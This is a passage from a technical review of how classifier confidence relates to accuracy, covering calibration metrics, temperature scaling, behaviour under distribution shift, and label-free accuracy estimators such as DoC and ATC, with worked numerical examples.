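Confidence can also help decide which predictions to trust. A hospital might accept a classifier's confident predictions and send the rest to a doctor. For this purpose, the order of the confidence values matters more than the exact values, and correct predictions should have higher confidence than incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure this error ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

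The model classifies three of the five photographs correctly and two incorrectly, which gives six pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in only two of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than chance.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. If it has a confidence of 0.8 on every input and is right on 80% of them, the confidence gap and ECE are both zero. But every comparison between a correct and an incorrect prediction is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Wenger and colleagues make the same point by noting that, when two classes are equally common, a model that always gives each a probability of 0.5 is calibrated but provides no useful information.

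Another model has a confidence of 1.0 on half its inputs, all correct, and 0.6 on the other half, of which 60% are correct. Its accuracy and average confidence are again both 0.8, and its ECE is again zero, but its AUROC is 0.81. A user who accepts only the predictions with a confidence of 1.0 will see no errors.

Conversely, a model can rank its errors perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that is right on half its inputs, with confidence 0.99 on those and 0.98 on the rest, gives every correct prediction higher confidence than every wrong one. But its average confidence is 0.985, while its accuracy is 0.5.

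Average confidence can't measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, because a mean doesn't depend on which prediction has which confidence. If we reassigned the five photographs' confidences so that the three correct predictions had the three highest values, the AUROC would rise from 0.33 to 1, but average confidence would stay at 0.802 and accuracy at 0.60.

Even when average confidence is a poor score for a model, the confidence of individual predictions can rank errors well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors from confidence, compared with 0.822 from the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class. That was a single training run on clean images. Kalita and Singh ran a broader collection of clean-data tests and found that,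 in every family of models they tried, confidence detected errors better on average than a score based on whether predictions stayed the same under mild image changes. For one group of networks, the difference in AUROC was 0.057, even though the stability score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures combine correctness and confidence for each input before averaging. The Brier score, in the form that Yang and colleagues use, is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

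$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The Brier score for top-class confidence is the average squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If a prediction has probability $r$ of being right, its expected contribution is $r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = r$. A model therefore cannot improve its expected score by reporting a confidence above or below $r$. In contrast, increasing $c$ always raises average confidence, even when $c$ is already above $r$.

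If models A and B each have one confidence for all their correct answers and another for all their errors, A's Brier score is 0.100 and B's is 0.034. B, which is less confident in its errors, is therefore better by Brier score, but A is better by average confidence.

The Brier score also responds to error ranking, as we can see by dividing it into two parts. Let $r(c)$ be the accuracy among inputs with confidence $c$. Then

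$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{mean of } (c - r(c))^2 + \text{mean of } r(c)\,(1 - r(c)).$$

The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error is small when the model's confidence separates its inputs into groups that it gets almost all right or almost all wrong. A model with a constant confidence of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.16, all of it refinement error. A model with a confidence of 1.0 on half its inputs and 0.6 on the other half has a score of 0.12. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have an accuracy of 0.8, so the difference comes from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

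Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training, depends only on the probability given to the true class. Guo and colleagues note that its expected value is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities of all the classes. When a prediction is wrong, confidence is instead the probability given to the wrong class, and one can't tell from it how much the true class received.

Log loss also has no upper limit. The classifier labels the fifth photograph, which shows a bird, as a cat, and gives bird a probability of only 0.007. The log loss for this photograph is 5.02, which is 70% of the total over the five. Such a large penalty is useful where a confident mistake is very harmful, but it means that a few inputs, or a few wrong labels, can determine the result.

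Neither the Brier score nor log loss isolates robustness. With a constant confidence of $q$, the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, so for any $q$ above 0.5 it improves as accuracy rises. That is reasonable for a measure of overall performance, but a change in the score could come from accuracy, calibration or error ranking. Changing the temperature can also alter both measures without changing any predicted class. Unlike average confidence, however, they do not keep improving as the logits grow unless the model makes no errors.

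### Temperature scaling

The standard way to reduce calibration error after training is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for modern neural networks in 2017. It sets the temperature $T$ to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data, and leaves the network's weights and predicted classes unchanged.

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single number, the best-fitting temperature, to test whether a two-class model was calibrated. If it was 1, the probabilities needed no rescaling.

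Temperature scaling calibrated many networks well by fitting a single number. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix increased the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network to 25.5%, because it had so many parameters that it overfitted the small held-out set. On the news dataset where the ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling increased it slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

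Because the gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, these results limit how large the gap can be. Before scaling, the CIFAR-100 network's average confidence could differ from its accuracy by at most 16.5 percentage points, and Guo and colleagues report that confidence was substantially higher than accuracy. After scaling, the two could differ by at most 1.3 points on the test data.

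Even on the data used for fitting, however, the best temperature does not have to make average confidence equal accuracy. The case of two classes shows why. Let $m_i$ be the logit margin of input $i$ and $b = 1/T$. Confidence is then

$$c_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b m_i}}.$$

The log loss is $\log(1+e^{-b m_i})$ if the prediction is right and $\log(1+e^{b m_i})$ if it is wrong. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-m_i(1-c_i)$ in the first case and $m_i c_i$ in the second, and both equal $-m_i(z_i - c_i)$. At the temperature with the lowest loss the derivatives add up to zero, so

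$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(z_i - c_i) = 0.$$

Average confidence equals accuracy when the same sum without the weights $m_i$ is zero. In the weighted sum, inputs with large margins count more, so slight over-confidence on them can balance large under-confidence on inputs with small margins.

Suppose half the inputs have a margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 4, and the model is right on 80% of each half. The table compares three temperatures.

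| How the temperature was chosen | $T$ | Confidence at margin 1 | Confidence at margin 4 | Average confidence | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.857 | +0.057 | 0.125 |
| Lowest log loss | 2.32 | 0.606 | 0.848 | 0.727 | −0.073 | 0.121 |
| Average confidence equal to accuracy | 1.48 | 0.663 | 0.937 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling changes the model from over-confident on average to under-confident, and it widens the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. Choosing the temperature to close that gap instead gives a higher ECE than either the unscaled model or the first temperature. No finite positive temperature can calibrate this model, because its accuracy is the same at both margins but its confidence is always higher at the larger one.

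Real networks are usually right more often when their margins are larger, so this example exaggerates the difference. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing the scale so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data. In its tests across several networks and datasets, this method calibrated about as well as ordinary temperature scaling.

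For two classes, Platt scaling also adds a constant to the scaled logit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case with a constant of zero. Fitting the constant makes the average probability of one chosen class equal that class's frequency in the data. Average confidence can still differ from accuracy, because confidence is the probability of whichever class the model predicts. Unlike a temperature, the constant can also change the model's predictions.

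Temperature scaling has a smaller effect on error ranking, but it can still change it. Kalita and Singh describe the ranking by confidence as unchanged, which is exact for two classes, where confidence depends only on the margin. With three classes, the order can reverse. At a temperature of 1, an input with logits of 1, 0 and −9 has a confidence of 0.731, and one with logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.691. At a temperature of 0.5, their confidences are 0.881 and 0.909. Each input keeps its predicted class, but a rule that accepts only the more confident input would now accept a different one.

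The table lists what each measure requires and what it cannot show. Every measure except average confidence requires the true classes, or at least a record of which predictions were correct.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predicted and true classes | Confidence, and so which predictions to trust |
| Average confidence | The highest probability for each input | Whether predictions are correct, and whether a rise comes from right or wrong answers |
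| Confidence gap | Average confidence and accuracy on the same data | Over- and under-confidence that cancel, and error ranking |
| ECE | Confidence and correctness for each input, and a choice of bins | The direction of the error, cancellation within bins, and error ranking |
| AUROC for errors | Confidence and correctness for each input, with at least one right and one wrong prediction | Accuracy, and whether confidence is too high or too low overall |
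| Brier score | Confidence and correctness for each input | Whether accuracy, calibration or error ranking caused a change |
| Log loss | The probability given to the true class of each input | The cause of a change, and whether a few confident errors dominate the result |

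## Whether average confidence tracks accuracy on corrupted and naturally shifted data

A classifier that is well calibrated on its source data has an average confidence close to its accuracy there, but the two may not stay close when the data change. A hospital might use average confidence to check whether its X-ray classifier has become less accurate, and by how much, or to choose the most robust of several classifiers. Average confidence could work for one of these tasks and not the other. For example, if every classifier's confidence fell by as much as its accuracy, but from a different starting level, average confidence would be a good way to monitor each classifier and a poor way to choose between them.

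### One model as image quality falls

*Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* tested softmax confidence as a monitoring signal in 2017 by applying increasing levels of Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression to handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. Confidence fell steadily on both datasets as compression increased, only on the digits as blur increased, and on neither as noise increased.

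Later papers usually cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019). Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, cite it for the observation that models become less accurate and less confident as images degrade. Kalita and Singh cite it for the finding that uncertainty estimates get worse under shift. Su and colleagues also cite Minderer and colleagues (2021) as reporting that large pretrained models are better calibrated and more robust to such changes.

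When images are corrupted, average confidence can fall by too little to match the drop in accuracy. Kalita and Singh ran 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 corruptions at five severities each. On the four noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse), average confidence exceeded accuracy by a mean of 0.38. Since average confidence cannot exceed 1, mean accuracy on these images was at most 0.62. The fully trained ResNet-20 head in their other experiment had a gap of only 0.04 on clean images.

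A gap also appeared in networks that were well calibrated on clean images. In another experiment, Kalita and Singh took four networks trained on ImageNet, gave each a new final layer for CIFAR-10, and tested them on six corruptions they generated themselves. On clean images the networks' ECE was at most 0.017, so average confidence was within 0.017 of accuracy. On the corrupted images, average confidence differed from accuracy by 0.091 on average.

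Confidence is better at detecting that data has shifted than at measuring how much accuracy has been lost. Kalita and Singh built an alarm for shifted data, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. The alarm reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 with confidence as the score and 0.76 with label stability, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why noise can leave confidence high

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The second photograph in the first table, a dog, has logits of 0 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for bird, which give a confidence of 0.909. If noise lowers all three logits by 3, the evidence for every class is weaker, but the confidence is still 0.909.

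Noise can also add evidence for a wrong class. Suppose it raises the bird logit from 0 to 5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The classifier now labels the dog a bird with a confidence of 0.876. Average confidence would barely change, although the prediction is now wrong.

Kalita and Singh found signs of this second effect. They reasoned that if noise is producing the prediction, removing some of the noise should change it, so they slightly blurred the noisy images and compared each network's output before and after. A score based on this comparison separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin.

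A third possibility is that noise enlarges the logits. The 2017 paper found that multiplying an image's pixel values by 1.3 raised the model's confidence, and adding noise can also increase the overall magnitude of the pixel values. But the paper did not test whether this explains its noise results.

Average confidence can't distinguish these cases from a harmless corruption, so Sui and colleagues, who study vision-language models (models that take both images and text), record two changes for each corrupted image. The first is how much more or less spread out the answer probabilities are than on the clean image. The second is how much better or worse confidence matches correctness, which can only be measured when the correct answer is known. In the dog-to-bird example, the spread hardly changes, but the match between confidence and correctness gets much worse.

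### Normal photographs of unfamiliar kinds

Confidence tracks accuracy even less closely when the images look normal. Su and colleagues trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on the subtypes they had left out. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. Across 22 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points on the unseen subtypes, but average confidence fell by only 2 to 16.

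A ResNet-50 trained on 25 broad ImageNet categories had 91.0% accuracy and 93.4% average confidence on subtypes it had seen in training. On unseen subtypes, its accuracy fell to 60.7% and its average confidence to 82.3%. As an estimate of accuracy, average confidence was therefore about 2 points too high before the shift and more than 21 points too high after it.

Su and colleagues then asked whether confidence would have fallen further if a corruption had caused the same loss of accuracy. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to images of the seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the point where ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen subtypes. They left out corruptions that never matched that loss. The table gives the results in percentage points.

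| Dataset | Approximate loss of accuracy | Loss of confidence, unseen subtypes | Loss of confidence, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 (living things from ImageNet) | 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 (man-made objects from ImageNet) | 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist (species grouped into orders) | 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy fell by about 28 points under both corruption and unseen subtypes, while confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 on unseen subtypes. If these proportions held for smaller shifts, a 10-point fall in average confidence could mean a loss of about 16 points of accuracy under corruption, or nearly 30 on unseen subtypes. The iNaturalist comparison is the weakest, because only three corruptions could match its small loss of accuracy.

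Su and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, so the results apply less directly to current practice, where most classifiers start from a pretrained model. Pretraining on ImageNet and recalibrating on the seen subtypes each reduced the over-confidence but did not remove it.

### Newer models

Hekler and colleagues found that three newer image models were under-confident on ordinary ImageNet images. They report that these models' ECE was substantially lower on naturally shifted images than on the source data, whereas the ECE of older models rose.

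A lower ECE under shift does not necessarily mean that confidence has tracked accuracy. Suppose a shift reduces a model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.76 and its average confidence from 0.77 to 0.75. The model is better calibrated on the shifted data, with the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinking from −0.09 to −0.01, but only because it was underconfident before the shift and its accuracy then fell more than its confidence. Its average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy on the shifted data, but the 2-point drop in confidence would give almost no indication of the 10-point drop in accuracy.

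ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, stayed under-confident even when the shift was severe. But a small ConvNeXt that Su and colleagues trained from scratch was over-confident by 25 points on unseen ImageNet subtypes. So we can't predict from a network's design alone whether its average confidence will be too high or too low.

The most encouraging measurements come from vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. *M-PFT* (2026) tested one on four naturally shifted versions of ImageNet: re-collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs selected for difficulty. Without any training on the task, the model had a mean ECE of 3.92 percentage points. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so the mean gap was also below 4 points.

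The paper reports that, after the prompts were adjusted with a method designed to improve calibration, the model's accuracy was 58.77% on the sketches and 86.06% on the renditions, with an ECE of about 2 points on each. Average confidence must therefore have been below 61% on the sketches and above 83% on the renditions. Accuracy differed between the two datasets by 27 points, and average confidence by at least 23. Average confidence tracked accuracy much more closely here than in the experiments of Su and colleagues, but this comparison is between two fixed datasets with different lists of classes, rather than within one stream of data as it deteriorates.

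### Effective robustness and the fair test

To choose between models, one first has to decide what counts as more robust, and effective robustness gives one answer. To calculate it, Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against source accuracy for 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that this line gives for a source accuracy of $x$, then the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

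$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big).$$

They fit the line after converting each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Suppose the shift lowers every standard model's accuracy by 0.6 on this scale. A standard model with a source accuracy of 0.80 would then reach 0.687 on the shifted data, and one with 0.90 would reach 0.832. The two models from the first section fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and from 0.90 to 0.76. Their effective robustness is +0.063 and −0.072, so the second is less robust than a standard model with the same source accuracy.

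On real data, a linear fit to source accuracy often explains almost all the variation in shifted accuracy among standard models. Taori and colleagues report an $r^2$ of 1.00 for a re-collected ImageNet test set and 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. Among highly accurate models, the main exceptions to this trend had trained on much more data, and the largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues cite for them was 2.1 percentage points. A useful score would have to detect differences of that size.

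This gives a fair test for average confidence: among models with the same source accuracy, do those with higher average confidence do better on shifted data? A standard way to answer it is the partial correlation,

$$r_{ct \cdot s} = \frac{r_{ct} - r_{cs}\, r_{st}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cs}^2)(1-r_{st}^2)}},$$

where $c$ stands for average confidence, $s$ for source accuracy and $t$ for accuracy on the shifted data. If average confidence had a correlation of 0.85 with source accuracy, and source accuracy one of 0.99 with shifted accuracy, then average confidence would have a correlation of 0.84 with shifted accuracy while adding nothing at all. The partial correlation would be zero.

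Kalita and Singh ran a test of this kind on their 13 ordinary models, but with perturbation consistency instead of average confidence. Perturbation consistency combines the stability of the predicted class with the stability of confidence. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on corrupted data with a rank correlation of 0.99. With clean accuracy held fixed, the partial rank correlation between perturbation consistency and accuracy on corrupted data was only 0.08.

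In the same experiment, a single model made consistency appear to predict effective robustness. The model had an under-trained head and an ECE of 0.59, and with it included, the rank correlation was 0.79. After Kalita and Singh removed it and refitted the line on the stretched scale, the correlation fell to 0.19, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

Direct tests of average confidence are hard to find. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that large benchmarks have rarely evaluated confidence and calibration measures as predictors in their own right. It includes these measures among its candidate predictors of performance gaps on corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

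### Choosing between models by average confidence

The best evidence for average confidence comes from Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*. They computed average confidence for many ImageNet classifiers and vision-language models on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Its rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-R was 0.829, and they describe the same correlation for ordinary ImageNet accuracy as relatively low.

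Average confidence correlates with shifted accuracy more strongly than source accuracy does here, so it must contain some information about this collection of models that source accuracy does not. If the partial correlation between average confidence and shifted accuracy, with source accuracy held fixed, were zero, average confidence would correlate with shifted accuracy no more strongly than source accuracy does. Tu and colleagues do not themselves present the result as a test with source accuracy held fixed.

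That information may mostly be about whether a model is a vision-language model or an ordinary classifier. If so, average confidence may be of little use for comparing models of the same kind. The two kinds follow different lines when shifted accuracy is plotted against source accuracy, and vision-language models don't all follow the same line either. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* also notes that pretraining and the choice of reference data affect the relation. Tu and colleagues compute average confidence on the shifted images, so their result doesn't show that average confidence on clean images would predict accuracy on shifted ones.

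Su and colleagues trained five network designs on the same data and reported each design's source accuracy, shifted accuracy and average confidence on the shifted images. These figures allow a small comparison within one kind of model. The table gives the rank correlation of each predictor with accuracy on unseen subtypes, calculated from these figures.

| Dataset | Source accuracy | Average confidence on unseen subtypes |
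|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Living-17 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Nonliving-26 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| iNaturalist | 1.0 | 0.4 |

On all four datasets, source accuracy predicted accuracy on unseen subtypes better than average confidence did. Most of the difference comes from the Vision Transformer, which was always the least accurate model on those subtypes but was more confident than either residual network on three datasets. Without it, average confidence would rank the other four models correctly on ImageNet and iNaturalist. Correlations among five models are crude, but a robustness score needs to handle cases like this, since one overconfident model is enough to lead to a bad choice.

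Tu and colleagues identify another way for average confidence to fail. A model that assigns every image to the same class with a probability of 1 has the highest possible average confidence, but its accuracy is only the frequency of that class. They therefore propose a score that also considers how predictions are spread over the classes. If $P$ is the table of output probabilities, with one row for each of $N$ images, the score begins with the matrix

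$$C = \frac{P^{\top}P}{N}.$$

The score is the cosine similarity between $C$ and a diagonal matrix of the estimated class frequencies. Suppose that two classes are equally common. A model that assigns probability 1 to every prediction and predicts each class half the time has 0.5 in both diagonal entries of $C$, and scores 1. A model that always predicts the first class with probability 1 has diagonal entries of 1 and 0, and scores 0.71. Both models have an average confidence of 1. However, the first model would still score 1 if it swapped the two classes and got every prediction wrong.

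*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared label-free scores for tracking accuracy across several corrupted and naturally shifted test sets. It found that scores based on confidence alone could become less reliable under shift, and that scores combining confidence with the spread of predictions agreed best with the true accuracy ranking.

Choosing a model by its confidence can fail badly when something in the image suggests the wrong answer. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked 30 vision-language models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. In some test sets, they pasted a sentence onto the image denying that a visible object was there. On these sets, the model chosen by confidence had an error rate more than 40 percentage points above the best model's. They observe that a misled model often remains confident, so the models fooled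 by the sentence were not necessarily less confident than the others.

Their own method predicts a model's error from how much it relies on the misleading cue. With one cue, the prediction is

$$\text{error} = \text{source error} + R\,d,$$

where $R$ is the extra error when the cue misleads, and $d$ is the share of questions on which it does. Suppose one model has a source error of 0.10 and an $R$ of 0.6, and another has a source error of 0.15 and an $R$ of 0.1. The first is better when the cue never misleads. When it misleads on half the questions, their errors are 0.40 and 0.20. No single ranking based on source data can be right in both cases, and that includes a ranking by average confidence on clean images. In the pasted-text tests, choosing by predicted error stayed within 3 points of the best model, though measuring $R$ and estimating $d$ require some labelled images.

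### Scores that reward steady confidence

Some scores instead reward a model whose confidence changes little when the images do. Kalita and Singh calculate the confidence deviation of one image as

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|c - c^{(k)}\big|,$$

where $c$ is the confidence on the clean image and $c^{(k)}$ the confidence after the $k$-th of $K$ mild changes. (Here $K$ counts changes, not classes.) Their consistency score is the average of $1-D$ and the fraction of changes that leave the predicted class the same.

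A classifier that gives the same output for every input has a deviation of zero and a perfect consistency score of 1. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 0.10.

The head that Kalita and Singh trained for only 50 steps comes close to this case, because its average confidence was only 0.255 and could not fall much further. Its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained head's 0.955. The published scores imply a mean confidence deviation of about 0.019 for the under-trained head and about 0.033 for the fully trained one. Ranking the heads by steadiness of confidence alone would therefore have put the under-trained head first, although it was less accurate.

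The deviation can also miss a change of class, because it compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes. An image that goes from "cat" at 0.9 to "dog" at 0.9 has a deviation of zero. Kalita and Singh tried two alternatives that respond to a change of class, one based on the probability of the original class and the other on the whole set of probabilities, but neither exposed the under-trained head.

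Confidence should fall when accuracy falls, so steady confidence is not desirable then. In Su and colleagues' tables, the Vision Transformer had the smallest drop in average confidence on three of the four datasets that all five networks shared. On all three, it was also the least accurate on unseen subtypes.

Measures that use labels can also reward a constant classifier if they measure only change. If the classes stay equally common, this classifier keeps 100% of its accuracy under any shift. On the example line above, a standard model with a source accuracy of 0.10 would score 0.058 on the shifted data, so the constant classifier would have an effective robustness of 0.042. Taori and colleagues guard against such misleading gains with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when one modifies a model. Replacing a standard model that scores 0.687 on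 the shifted data with the constant classifier would give a relative robustness of −0.587.

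## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

The best-supported use of average confidence is to estimate one classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. For example, a hospital can estimate how accurate a classifier is on X-rays from a new site without labelling them. Average confidence usually falls by less than accuracy when the data shift, but the hospital can partly correct for this using labelled X-rays it already has.

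### Three estimators

The simplest estimate of accuracy on shifted data $T$ is the average confidence on that data:

$$\hat a_{\mathrm{AC}} = \mathrm{AC}(T).$$

It is exact when the confidence gap on the shifted data is zero.

Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues introduced, starts from the accuracy $a_S$ on labelled source data $S$ and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

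$$\hat a_{\mathrm{DoC}} = a_S - \big(\mathrm{AC}(S) - \mathrm{AC}(T)\big).$$

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 on source data, and its average confidence is 0.90 on source data and 0.75 on shifted data. Average confidence estimates the shifted accuracy as 0.75. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy, which gives 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. This is the same as taking the shifted confidence and subtracting the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy on source data, 0.75 − 0.10. DoC is therefore exact when the classifier is as over-confident on the shifted data as on the source data.

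Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replace the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), first finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of source inputs with confidence below $t$ equals the source error rate. The estimate is then the share of shifted inputs at or above the same threshold:

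$$P_S(c < t) = 1 - a_S, \qquad \hat a_{\mathrm{ATC}} = P_T(c \ge t).$$

(Their paper prints average confidence as an estimate of error and reverses the sign of the difference in DoC. As printed, the DoC formula would make the estimated error fall as confidence fell.)

ATC needs the individual confidences, so the table continues the example with ten inputs in each set. The source accuracy is 0.80, so two of the ten source inputs must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.80 works.

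| Data | Confidences | Average | Share at or above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shifted, case 1 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shifted, case 2 | 0.93 seven times, 0.33 three times | 0.75 | 0.70 |

ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.50 in case 1 and 0.70 in case 2. The other two estimators produce the same estimate in both cases because they use only the mean.

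The model will misclassify some inputs above the threshold and correctly classify some below it. Garg and colleagues point out that fitting the threshold makes these two groups equal in size on the source data. ATC's accuracy estimate is exact on the shifted data if the groups are also equal in size there.

DoC and ATC avoid the worst effects of logit scale because they return the source accuracy when applied to the source data. For the classifier head that Kalita and Singh trained for only 50 steps, average confidence would underestimate accuracy on clean data by 54 percentage points, while DoC and ATC would estimate it correctly. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) that ATC depends only on how the score orders the inputs. With two classes, changing the temperature preserves that order, so it cannot change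 the estimate.

DoC's correction can also make the estimate worse. The under-confident model in the previous section whose accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.76 has an average confidence on the shifted data that is within 0.01 of its accuracy there. DoC estimates 0.84 because it corrects for the original under-confidence of 0.09, which no longer applies.

### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

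Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet on six naturally shifted test sets: three versions of a re-collected ImageNet and one set each of video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

They also tried a version of DoC that learns how much accuracy drops for a given drop in confidence. For each network, they measured both drops on artificially corrupted ImageNet images, whose labels they knew, and fitted a straight line. They then used the line to predict the network's accuracy on the natural shifts. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. Its last column covers ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected to be hard for ImageNet classifiers.

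| Estimate | Six natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| DoC, formula | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC, line fitted on corruptions | 5.0 | 38.9 |

(A second table in the paper gives 8.7 for average confidence on the natural shifts, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Average confidence estimated accuracy much better than assuming that accuracy had not changed, and fitting a line to the fall in confidence removed almost half of the remaining error. The fitted version beat average confidence on each kind of natural shift, but no version was usable on ImageNet-A. When the line was fitted on natural shifts instead, the error there fell only to 29 points.

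The line works only if accuracy falls with confidence in the same way on the new data as on the data used to fit it. When Guillory and colleagues fitted it on natural shifts and tested it on a group of blurs and other corruptions, its error was 9.6 points. On the same corruptions, the formula without any fitting had an error of 4.3 points, and average confidence had an error of 7.5. The line also helped less with networks trained partly on artificially altered images, perhaps because those networks lose less accuracy on corruptions than on natural shifts.

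Other methods looked as good as DoC when tested only on corruptions, but did worse on natural shifts. One of them measures the Fréchet distance between the source and shifted data in a network's internal features. With a line fitted on some corruptions and tested on others, its error was 3.8 points, against 3.9 for DoC. On the natural shifts, its error was 11.3 points.

Guillory and colleagues report that, under natural shifts, confidence-based estimates of accuracy were too high at nearly every point they plotted. A hospital deciding whether a classifier is safe to use should worry more about overestimating its accuracy than about underestimating it by the same amount.

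### Thresholding on a wider range of data

Garg and colleagues held each model fixed, estimated its accuracy on many shifted datasets and averaged the absolute errors. Their data included photographs, satellite images, product reviews and online comments. They tried ATC with confidence and with negative entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more concentrated. They applied each method before and after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points. All the columns except the first give errors after scaling.

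| Source data and shift | Average confidence, before scaling | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.13 | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.62 | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.50 | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 33.53 | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
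| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 8.01 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| ENTITY-30, familiar subpopulations | 28.82 | 14.30 | 13.46 | 7.75 | 7.64 |
| ENTITY-30, new subpopulations | 44.02 | 26.27 | 25.42 | 14.30 | 10.57 |

ENTITY-30 groups ImageNet classes into 30 broad categories. The new subpopulations are kinds of object that belong to these categories but did not appear in training.

Temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence by two thirds on the natural ImageNet shifts. It also made DoC almost redundant on most of the data, because the two estimates differ by exactly the source confidence gap, which scaling usually makes small. DoC was still far better on the satellite images, which suggests that a sizeable gap remained. On a dataset of cell images, average confidence was slightly better, with an error of 4.84 after scaling against 5.98 for DoC.

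Thresholding had the lowest error in every row, but the best score to threshold varied. Entropy did better than confidence on natural ImageNet shifts but worse on corruptions, where temperature scaling raised entropy's error from 2.61 to 4.89. The table is therefore not firm evidence that the error would be as low as 0.80 on other data.

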